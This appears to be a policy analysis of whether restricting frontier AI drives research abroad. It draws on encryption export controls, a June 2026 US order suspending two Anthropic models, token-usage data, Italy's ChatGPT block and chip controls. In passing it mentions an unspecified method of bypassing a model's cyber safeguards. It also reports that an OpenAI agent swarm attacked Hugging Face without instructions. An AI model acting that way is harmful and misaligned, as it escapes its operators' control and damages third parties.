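The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), requested by Congress, gave two purposes for the controls. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which senior intelligence officials accepted they could not prevent forever. The other was to let the government watch and influence what companies developed. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that this influence extended to the strength of encryption sold in the United States, because most companies did not want to pay for two versions of a product. From 1997 the government let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to building in key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the key.

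The Council's committee included lawyers, computer scientists and people from the intelligence community. It concluded that widespread use of encryption was "inevitable in the long run" and did more good than harm. It recommended allowing exports of DES and gradually relaxing the other controls, without abolishing them.

### Counting foreign encryption products

US software companies complained that the controls made them lose sales to foreign rivals. To find out what those rivals offered, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999), in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, updated a survey that had run from 1993 to 1997. They searched the web and requested information through internet mailing lists, and found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

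| | December 1997 | May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign products | 656 | 805 |
| Countries making them | 29 | 35 |
| Products from the United Kingdom | 119 | 139 |
| Products from Germany | 76 | 104 |
| Products from Japan | 6 | 18 |
| Products from Mexico | 1 | 6 |
| US products | 963 | Not recounted |

At least 167 of the foreign products used ciphers with longer keys than DES, and US companies still had trouble exporting such ciphers. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign products about as good on average as American ones. So by 1999 the controls could no longer do much to stop a determined foreign buyer from getting strong encryption from a non-American supplier.

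The survey is much weaker evidence that the controls created this industry. The count of foreign products grew by 23% in 17 months, or about 16% a year, during an internet boom that would have produced new encryption products under any rules. Some of the growth came from better searching. For example, five of Mexico's six products belonged to Seguridata, a company founded in 1996, and the earlier survey may have missed them. Hoffman and colleagues did not recount US products, though they expected that number to have risen too. There is no count from before the controls, which were already decades old when the first survey began. Without these counts, nobody can calculate a leakage rate. Hoffman and colleagues left the causes of the growth to later research.

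Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the study, and two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, which wanted to keep foreign messages readable, reported that US software still dominated world markets, although foreign products that claimed strong encryption could hurt US sales. It also found that every major producing country controlled encryption exports to some extent, so foreign companies faced some restrictions too.

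Individual companies give better evidence of cause. Baltimore Technologies, a London-based company, sold a program called WebSecure for people using the 40-bit export versions of American web browsers. It sent their traffic through its own software, which used 128-bit keys. Nobody would have needed it without the US rule. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, broke into internet banking by offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. In 1998 an advisory committee on US encryption exports reported that Brokat had half of the European market for internet banking software and earned at most a tenth of its revenue from encryption, so the control had helped it into a market much larger than encryption. The American company RSA Data Security did some of its work abroad. In January 1999 it opened a subsidiary in Australia and hired two local programmers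 there to develop strong encryption for customers outside the United States.

The success of Check Point of Israel, the largest in the survey, is harder to attribute to the controls. The company had 23% of the world firewall market in 1997, but its main product kept intruders out of networks, and encryption was one of its features. It also sold weaker versions, including a 48-bit cipher of its own that it described as exportable.

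If the controls had been the main support of the foreign industry, its share of products should have shrunk once they were gone. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) found that 546 of 865 products, or 63%, were foreign, compared with 41% in December 1997. The earlier survey searched differently, so the size of the increase means little, but there is no sign that the foreign industry declined without US controls to protect it.

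The controls probably diverted some business abroad, but nobody knows how much. They may also have done part of what the government wanted. Foreigners who used ordinary American software had weak encryption for years, and the study by Commerce and the National Security Agency suggested that the rules might have discouraged American companies from improving their products. Research seems to have suffered less than sales, because cryptographers could generally publish their papers. In October 2000, after an open competition to replace DES, the US government chose a design by two Belgians.

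### Bernstein's source code and the rules of 2000

The controls came closest to restricting research in the case of Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley. He had devised an encryption method called Snuffle, and in 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a paper about it along with the source code. The department said he did. Bernstein sued in 1995 with the Electronic Frontier Foundation's support, and the department then dropped the licence requirement for the paper but kept it for the code.

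In 1994 the State Department allowed Phil Karn, an engineer, to export a textbook that printed the source code of several ciphers, but refused to let him export a disk with the same code on it. In 1997 the makers of PGP, an email encryption program, used this difference to get their program abroad. They published its source code as a set of books, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program there.

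In 1996 a federal judge ruled in Bernstein's case that source code is speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion with no firm deadline and no court review. That autumn the appeals court agreed to rehear the case before more judges, which cancelled the ruling's force as a precedent. It sent the case back to the lower court after the government changed the rules. The clearest surviving precedent is from April 2000, when another appeals court held in a law professor's similar case that the First Amendment protects source code.

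The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers in most countries after a single technical review. Anyone could put encryption source code on the internet if they told the government where to find it. Exports to embargoed countries remained banned. Encryption therefore still faced some restrictions that other published research does not. EPIC, an American privacy group that surveyed governments about their encryption policies in those years, reported that rules were being relaxed internationally as well.

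Several pressures to loosen the encryption controls arrived at once, and it's hard to rank them. George Washington University's own page about its 1999 count, *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, claims only that the survey "arguably" led to changes. The government was also losing in court, the industry was lobbying Congress, and a code-breaking machine had shown in 1998 that the permitted keys were too short. The availability of encryption products abroad made the controls easier to abandon, even though no one had shown that the controls had caused that availability.

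### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026, alongside a stronger model, Mythos 5, for selected users. Three days later the Commerce Department told the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The government has not published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) identifies its likely basis as a 2018 law that lets the department tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters for sales of chip technology to China, but never for anything this broad.

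According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government was worried about a method of getting round the model's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find, but it complied. Export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order covered foreigners inside the country as well as abroad. As *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. As with the NeurIPS handbook, the effect went well beyond what the government had asked for, though this time the company had little choice.

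On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Fable 5 came back the next day with new safeguards. Some cybersecurity questions were then sent to an older model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

The order allowed Anthropic to go on developing models, so it was not a research moratorium. But it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so foreign scientists who had worked on the two models could no longer lawfully use them. There appear to be no public figures on how much research this delayed.

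Reactions abroad were quick. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* quotes the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, warning against having only one option, and a specialist at the Carnegie Endowment who thought open Chinese models would make an attractive backup for some purposes. The European Union had launched a programme to depend less on foreign technology in early June, before the order. Gordon (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*, reports that Japan suggested it might turn instead to OpenAI, another American company.

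### Chinese models on OpenRouter

The most often cited figures come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between more than 400 AI models. It measures use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, reprinted from Nikkei Asia, reports that Chinese models handled 25 trillion tokens in the last week of June. That was more than double the figure at the end of May and 78% more than US models handled, which implies a US total of about 14 trillion.

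The 25 trillion covers OpenRouter's customers in general, although the headline names US firms and credits the restrictions. The article also reports that Chinese models had overtaken US ones several times since February. According to Quartz (2026), US companies sent Chinese models more than 30% of their tokens in every week from 8 February, with a peak of 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Most of the shift had therefore happened before anybody lost access to Fable 5.

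Weekly figures allow a rough test of the rest. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), one analyst's study of OpenRouter's data, gives each maker's share of tokens through June. Adding up the Chinese makers gives this:

| Week | All tokens | Chinese makers | Anthropic | OpenAI and Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 trillion | 67% | 19% | 14% |
| 9–15 June (order on the 12th) | 29 trillion | 68% | 21% | 12% |
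| 16–22 June | 32 trillion | 67% | 18% | 12% |
| 23–29 June | 32 trillion | 66% | 18% | 12% |

The Chinese share was about two-thirds throughout. Token use of Chinese models grew by about 22% between the first week and the second, when Fable 5 was available for about half the time, and by only about 7% over the next two weeks. If customers had rushed from Anthropic to Chinese models because of the order, growth should have been faster in those last two weeks.

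Anthropic handled 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June. It would have handled 6.6 trillion had it kept the 20.7% share of its release week, so the order may have reduced its traffic by about one trillion tokens a week. Even if all of those tokens had gone to Chinese models, they would explain less than a tenth of the rise of more than 12 trillion that Nikkei found. Fable 5 might have kept gaining, which would make the loss larger. After only four days on a similar service run by Vercel, it was receiving 22 requests for every 100 sent to Anthropic's previous leading model.

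The data have faults. The analyst's table gives the Chinese company Z.ai no share in early June, although the same study's daily figures imply about 2%. Correcting this would make the later Chinese gain smaller still. DigitalToday also reports total OpenRouter traffic of 47 trillion tokens for the week ending 15 June, while the table gives 29 trillion. Estimates of the Chinese lead range from 78% in Nikkei's figures to more than four to one in an undated sheet by the consultancy Sinolytics, though nobody disputes that Chinese models were ahead.

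Price explains much of their popularity. According to Gordon, a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5. Several American AI companies had also just moved customers from flat subscriptions to per-token pricing, and DigitalToday reports that Amazon, Uber, Walmart and others responded by capping use or steering staff to cheaper models. Free offers also raise token counts. Sinolytics links a jump of about 150% in weekly volume to free versions of a Tencent model and one from the American company Nvidia.

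A new model also complicates the comparison. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June, within days of the order. Anyone could download its weights, and it cost about a fifth as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, which it nearly matched on one test of agent work. *Quantitative Analysis* treats GLM-5.2 as the main beneficiary of Fable 5's absence. It may have been, since some programmers were certainly looking for a replacement. But a cheap model of that quality would have attracted customers in any month, and most of its gain seems to have come from other Chinese makers, whose combined share fell by about eight percentage points as Z.ai's rose by nearly seven.

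Events after 1 July support the same conclusion. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's service rose from 11% in April to 29% in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that the share reached 62% on 22 August, when Fable 5 had been back for seven weeks. Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis*, which uses company spending records, found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, 1.1 percentage points more than in June. If the order made companies reluctant to rely on American models even after it ended, that reluctance did not stop them from paying Anthropic.

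Both services also cover only a small part of the market. Fortune (2026), citing Ramp, reports that 6.1% of businesses that buy AI paid for platforms offering open models in July. Large customers often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those tokens don't pass through OpenRouter.

### What use can tell us about research

Token counts show which models people run, and a company can run a Chinese model without any research moving to China. Z.ai must have trained GLM-5.2 before the order, because training and testing such a model takes far longer than four days. The order could at most have helped Z.ai sell it.

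Sales can pay for later research, but token counts are a poor measure of sales. In June, open-weight models had 29% of the tokens on Vercel's service but under 4% of the spending, while the four leading US laboratories received 95% of the spending. Similarly, Anthropic received about half of all spending on OpenRouter in August with 12% of the tokens, according to Fortune (2026). A rival that gained a trillion cheap tokens a week for 18 days would therefore have earned little to spend on research. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 30% on the first trading day after the order, though the launch of GLM-5.2 would also have lifted them. That rise may matter more than the extra sales, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money.

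The order could have slowed Chinese laboratories slightly. Anthropic does not sell its models in China, but it has accused Chinese companies of using the output of its models to train their own, a technique called distillation. While Fable 5 was off, nobody could distil it. Such an effect could make a leakage rate negative, though 18 days was too short for it to have much effect.

A restriction that lasted years would give foreign companies time to rewrite their software around another supplier, as European banks did with Brokat, and investors could count on the gap lasting. The encryption case suggests that rivals can then expand from a small opening into a larger market. The June order was too short to test this.

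### Italy's block of ChatGPT

The June data do not show how losing a model affects the people who work with it. The closest evidence comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns at the beginning of April 2023 and lifted the block four weeks later, after OpenAI had responded to those concerns. To study the block's effect, economists compared the public GitHub activity of programmers in Italy with that of programmers in nearby countries.

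Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 professional users and found that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days without ChatGPT, then recovered. People still quote this figure, but Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced it in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covers over 36,000 users. They found no systematic change in the overall output of experienced programmers, and a small decline in their routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on those first two days. They attribute this to ChatGPT's code often being wrong at the time, which led beginners to lose time to mistakes they did not notice.

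Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Code*. They compared users in Italy with users in France and Portugal, 88,022 in all, from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Productivity, measured by new projects, code contributions and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%, and beginners had gained the most from access. Programmers also took up fewer new programming languages.

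Much of the disagreement probably comes from the different lengths of time the studies cover. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the four working days before the block with the four after it, just ahead of Easter, but a delay in a programming project can take weeks to show. The 6.4% figure is therefore the better guide to a lasting restriction. It averages over everybody, including people who never used ChatGPT, so the loss to regular users would have been larger. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that some programmers in Kreitmeir and Raschky's study may also have avoided the block with a VPN, which makes a user appear to be in another country. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it had not changed their results much.

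Neither study measured whether work moved from Italy to the comparison countries. Such moves would make the Italian loss look too large, but they seem unlikely over four weeks, since few employers would reassign a project so fast. The Italian programmers mostly kept working in Italy, with slightly worse tools or a VPN. A VPN was no use in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched off its models everywhere. No government could have recalled GLM-5.2 in the same way once people had copies on their own machines.

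## Whether frontier AI research could move to another country

The June 2026 order took two models away from their users but did not stop anyone from training new ones. Much AI research needs only researchers and methods, and can move to another country about as easily as the people who do it. Frontier training also needs chips, electricity and a great deal of money, and the chips come from a few companies that the US government and its allies can regulate.

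### Research that needs little computing power

People can do much of machine learning research on modest hardware. Learning theory takes pen and paper, and a doctoral student can test a new way of fine-tuning a model (training a finished model further for a particular job) on a few rented chips. Open weights have made this easier, since researchers can study a large model without training one. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared official open-weight releases with versions that outside developers had fine-tuned. In every size class, the best outside versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. Their advantage was largest for small models and narrowed as models grew, which suggests that progress on the biggest models still depends on the few organisations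 with enough computing power to train them.

Research methods spread quickly between countries, in both directions. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering, but did not publish its training method. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on many tests, and published its training method. Within days Jiayi Pan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the main effect for under $30 in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles. This was far short of reproducing R1, but a capable group abroad may need only days to pick up a published method and only months to work out an unpublished one.

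A national ban on AI research would be hard to enforce. Brookings argued in 2023 that breaches would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have many permitted uses. That is true of small projects, such as a student working with four chips. Researchers abroad could also easily replace the banned work, since Chinese institutions already publish more AI papers than American ones and have plenty of people who could take the obvious next steps. The world would mainly lose ideas that only one group was likely to have, and there is no way to count them.

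### Where the chips and data centres are

Brookings' point about enforcement is weaker for frontier training, which takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in large buildings. Nvidia, a California company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. Only the Dutch company ASML supplies the most advanced machines that TSMC uses to print circuits. Because TSMC's factories rely on American tools and software, US export rules also apply to chips they make for Chinese customers. A US moratorium would not bind a laboratory in Beijing, as Brookings said, but US rules already limit which chips that laboratory can buy.

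Most AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified was there and about 15% was in China, though it had found only a minority of such machines. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

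A US company that wanted to leave would therefore have few places to go. In Epoch AI's data, all countries other than the United States and China together have a tenth of the computing power. New sites are possible, and in May 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. But Nvidia needs a US licence to send advanced chips there, and a US government that had banned frontier training at home could refuse the licence or grant it on condition that nobody used the chips for banned work.

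The ban could also apply to people. Since 2022, US rules have barred American citizens and residents, wherever they live, from helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips without a licence. A similar rule for frontier training would apply to a US engineer in Abu Dhabi as well as one in San Francisco. Leahy and Alfour point out in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that well-known founders have already set up abroad, including Yann LeCun, who left Meta to start a company in France. But LeCun was not escaping a restriction, and no frontier developer appears to have moved its training out of the United States to escape one.

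Electricity is a smaller obstacle than it looks, at least for China, which generates about twice as much as the United States. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity, and that spare power is no use without advanced chips and memory. Cheap power does help Chinese companies run less efficient chips.

Training data is becoming harder to copy. Qian cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training, in which developers refine a model with specialised data and practice tasks, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Chinese laboratories still buy much of this material from abroad. Funding is also an obstacle, as few governments or investors outside the United States, China and the Gulf could finance a rival on the scale of Anthropic,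 which, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, is preparing a stock market listing that should value it at over two trillion dollars.

### What the chip controls have done

US chip controls are the closest thing to a test of whether a government can hold back frontier research in another country. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell China chips above certain performance thresholds and the equipment to make them. Nvidia designed slower versions for the Chinese market, and the US government tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that sorted countries into three tiers, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May, before its main obligations took effect (*Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026).

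The policy has since loosened in places. Under a January 2026 rule, officials review eligible Chinese buyers' licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips case by case instead of presuming refusal, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026). Yet NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Beijing has avoided the H200 to develop its own chip industry. US rules therefore do not explain the whole compute gap, because part of China's shortage is its government's choice and US companies would have spent more on chips than Chinese ones even without controls.

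Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls, says that lack of compute is what holds Chinese laboratories back and that loopholes have kept them close to US laboratories. Qian's comparison of employers also finds that a chip shortage gives researchers at Chinese laboratories less freedom to try out ideas, and that they earn roughly an eighth of what US laboratories pay. Neither source measures how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls, which is needed to estimate the controls' effect.

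*Mutually Assured Deregulation* takes the opposite view and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies. The study found no evidence that the controls hindered innovation at the affected companies, which spent more on research and filed more patents. This is plausible, since a Chinese chip designer gains customers when Nvidia cannot sell to them, much as Brokat gained from the encryption rules. But the study covers chip companies, and an AI laboratory that has to wait five years for a good domestic chip is worse off in the meantime, even if the chip's designer files more patents.

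Some evidence suggests that Chinese researchers turned to more efficient methods. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 controls Chinese research put relatively more emphasis on running models cheaply, compressing them and fine-tuning them with few resources. They also looked at "forks" on GitHub, which are copies of a project that programmers make to work on it. Around major US policy events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among those associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States.

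That is about one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, which is a small effect per project, but there are many projects. Jin and colleagues call the pattern an association. The effect of the controls is also hard to isolate because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the first ones, and interest in language models would have surged in China anyway. Comparing China with the United States removes the part of that surge that both countries shared, but China may have had more catching up to do.

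DeepSeek is the usual example of what a lab can do with limited chips. It trained V3, the model on which it built R1, in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. This was impressive engineering, but those figures leave out experiments before the final run, and DeepSeek could buy H800s legally until the US tightened the rules in late 2023.

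Chinese laboratories have also obtained compute by stockpiling chips before the rules changed and by remotely renting advanced ones in Southeast Asian data centres, a loophole that NDTV describes as hard to close. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that enforcement is difficult because officials would have to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer in a third country passes it on, and prevent restricted customers from renting equivalent power or combining many weaker chips. The controls themselves give officials no way to do any of this. A frontier training run is harder to hide than a crate of chips, but a moratorium that relied on chip licences to stop companies from moving would have the same weakness.

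The controls have probably slowed frontier training in China, and they may have encouraged work on efficient methods and domestic chips. Chinese laboratories nonetheless stayed within months of American ones.

### How far open-weight models trail

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones vary. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had reached earlier. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. The stronger of the two comes from a company outside US jurisdiction.

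Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated in a report that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind the US frontier and further behind on some tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models lag by about seven months on average, ChinaTalk reports. Both estimates can be right, since Epoch AI's is an average over several years and Mozilla's is a comparison on a single day. They also use different tests, and developers can tune a model to do well on a popular one.

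All of these figures are based on public release dates, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI often wait months to release their best models. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for this reason. The correction matters for a halt on new training because US companies would still have their unreleased models.

No government, including China's, can recall published weights like those of GLM-5.2. Chip controls may slow the training of the next Chinese model, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* observes, but they cannot stop a company from releasing one it has already trained. During a US moratorium, researchers everywhere, including in the United States, could keep downloading the newest Chinese weights unless Congress banned that too.

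### Whether Chinese laboratories could keep pace alone

Based on Raschka's figure, Chinese models would take the lead about three months into a US halt only if Chinese laboratories kept advancing at the same speed with no American models ahead of them. ChinaTalk compares these laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader, and calls the practice drafting. Drafting includes distillation (training on another company's output), buying specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price, and reading about methods that someone else has already paid to test.

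Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of distilling its models, which means training their own models on the answers. In February 2026 it reported about 16 million exchanges with its models, some 13 million of them by MiniMax, and in September it attributed 151 million to Alibaba. Anthropic has since hidden its models' full reasoning and tightened its checks, and thinks it has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. ChinaTalk doubts that these measures solve the problem, because resellers still offer access through foreign proxies, and a programmer who uses a model as a coding agent can see every action it takes, even if its reasoning is hidden.

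Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, IFP estimated that a 16-fold compute advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It then used the little evidence available, including DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, to estimate that distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover 6.5 of those months. The remaining lead of about 6.5 months matches the observed lead.

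The estimate depends heavily on the 16. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth about 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. If every doubling is worth the same, the lead that compute alone would produce is

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(US compute ÷ Chinese compute)

Parrack's figures give quite different results. By those figures, the United States has nine times as much compute as China, and one leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. The last column below shows how far the predicted lead is from the actual lead of 6.5 months.

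| US compute advantage | Lead from compute alone | Months that Chinese laboratories must gain by drafting |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 |
| 9 to 1 | About 10 months | About 4 |
| 3.5 to 1 | About 6 months | None |

If the first row is right, Chinese laboratories owe half of their position to American work. If the last row is right, their own chips account for their position, and they would lose little if the Americans stopped. ChinaTalk estimates that drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, because distillation is only one part of it. The compute figures are uncertain enough that it could be worth much less.

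If IFP's figures are right, Chinese laboratories are 6.5 months behind US companies. If US companies permanently stopped training new models, Chinese laboratories would match the last American models after 6.5 months if they kept learning from those models as well as before, or after 13 months if they had only their own compute. They would then have nobody to follow, and the world's frontier would run about 13 months behind where the United States would have taken it. A US halt of less than six months would end before anyone had caught up.

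Hardly any of this is leakage, because Chinese laboratories would mostly be training models they would have trained anyway. The halt would increase training abroad only slightly, or even reduce it. The frontier could still advance with a leakage rate of zero, which is what Brookings had in mind. For someone who worries about dangerous models, the length of the delay is more useful than the leakage rate.

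A moratorium could increase AI research abroad by making chips cheaper. US companies buy most of the world's advanced chips. If they stopped buying them for training, chips and rented compute would become cheaper for everyone else, just as oil becomes cheaper when some countries agree to burn less of it. Export controls would keep the cheaper chips from reaching China directly, but not from reaching the Southeast Asian data centres where Chinese companies rent compute. Nobody appears to have estimated this effect. Parrack, who thinks the United States can safely slow down, lists a failure of the export controls among the ways that argument could go wrong.

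### Whether restrictions stop research or scatter it

Critics who debated a pause on an online forum in 2023 went further than Brookings. They expected a pause to drive research underground and to countries with looser rules. They predicted that the least cautious researchers would leave first, or would stay and train models remotely on foreign machines. Cases in other fields partly support this. Gilbert took an experiment to England, and US companies hired abroad when they could not get visas for foreign workers. But most scientists who faced restrictions stayed where they were, and neither case involved anything as hard to move as a frontier training run.

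It is also unclear whether China would be less careful in every respect. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public that could influence opinion to pass security assessments and register their algorithms. However, *Who Does Withholding Delay?* notes that the rules exclude research and internal use. They would not apply to a laboratory that trained a dangerous model and kept it to itself, the case that most worries supporters of a moratorium.

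One reply to the critics is that industry clusters are hard to build, so when regulation destroys one, it rarely reappears elsewhere. Its main example is nuclear power. US rules made new reactors uneconomic from the late 1970s. Other countries could continue, but most of the reactors they build today are of types that date from before 1970. An experimental molten-salt reactor in northwestern China produces 2 megawatts, while a US experiment of the same kind produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s.

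Nuclear power is weak evidence on whether restrictions move research abroad. The American molten-salt experiment ended because the government chose to fund another design, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned the public against reactors in many countries at once. COVID-19 vaccines are slightly better evidence. Russia and China approved vaccines before Western regulators did, but the highly effective mRNA vaccines came from companies in the United States and Germany, so looser rules did not make up for weaker laboratories in the most important technology. AI is different because China already has its own cluster and would not need to attract anyone from California.

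A second reply is that a moratorium would make research more expensive by forcing it abroad or into hiding, and people do less of something when it costs more. This elementary economic argument is hard to dispute, and it fits the evidence from visas, where the average company replaced fewer than half of the missing workers abroad. But it doesn't show how much research would disappear, and it applies only to people under the moratorium. A Chinese laboratory's costs would stay the same, and could fall if chips got cheaper.

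The table above suggests that the strength of the third reply, that foreign laboratories draw on US results, depends on the compute ratio. It also depends on the kind of halt. If US companies stopped training but kept selling access to their best models, distillers would have plenty of time to learn from models that were no longer improving. If companies kept training but held each model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would lose six months of new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk expects that the true gap would hold or even widen.

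### Amodei's proposal and the objection about China

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made the most prominent call for a slowdown in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He proposed three steps. AI companies would first give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

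Amodei supports "pacing" rather than a moratorium, so that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Competition from China also limits the plan. Qian quotes Amodei's admission that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead before Chinese projects pull ahead. The plan therefore includes tighter chip controls, a crackdown on smuggling and measures against distillation, to make the lead as large as possible before any slowdown. An opinion article in The New Indian Express describes a tension in asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two goals are compatible if most of the lead comes from chips, but harder to reconcile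 if it comes from working faster.

President Trump rejected the idea within days. He told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, and called the companies' fears a hoax. He also claimed that China would gain most from an American slowdown and that existing criminal and regulatory powers were enough, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'*. China's foreign ministry also criticised calls to curb AI out of fear. Representative Ro Khanna of California, by contrast, called for a full pause on AI that improves itself, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*.

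Trump's objection applies much more to a long US halt than to a modest slowdown. By IFP's figures, US laboratories that halved their compute would lose one doubling, or 3.25 months of lead, and would still have eight times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. A laboratory with 3.5 times the compute does research only about 1.9 times as fast, because research does not divide neatly among machines. US laboratories could therefore match Chinese research speed with a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety work and customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, also recommends that the United States slow down alone if necessary and move to an international arrangement as soon as possible.

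These estimates would not persuade everyone, since people in Washington do not agree on how large a lead is enough. Qian asked several of them and got no clear answer. If the answer is always "larger", the United States will never feel free to slow down, whatever happens to Chinese models.

### Agreements with China and the problem of checking them

An agreement that included China would address substitution directly, as the flu researchers' pause did. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic concluded that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for such international coordination. IFP recommends that American and Chinese officials use their existing talks on AI to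 develop ways to verify such coordination.

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan for China has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which Amodei models on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missiles. The article objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions. Similarly, the partial nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

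Limits on chips are easier to verify than limits on ideas. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft, would cap the computing operations used to train a model, and inspectors would track chips and verify how their owners use them. Tracking would be easier because only a few factories make advanced chips. But these checks would require access to data centres or equipment built into the chips, and governments would have to agree to both. The checks would also do little to prevent research on small machines, which the draft would ban.

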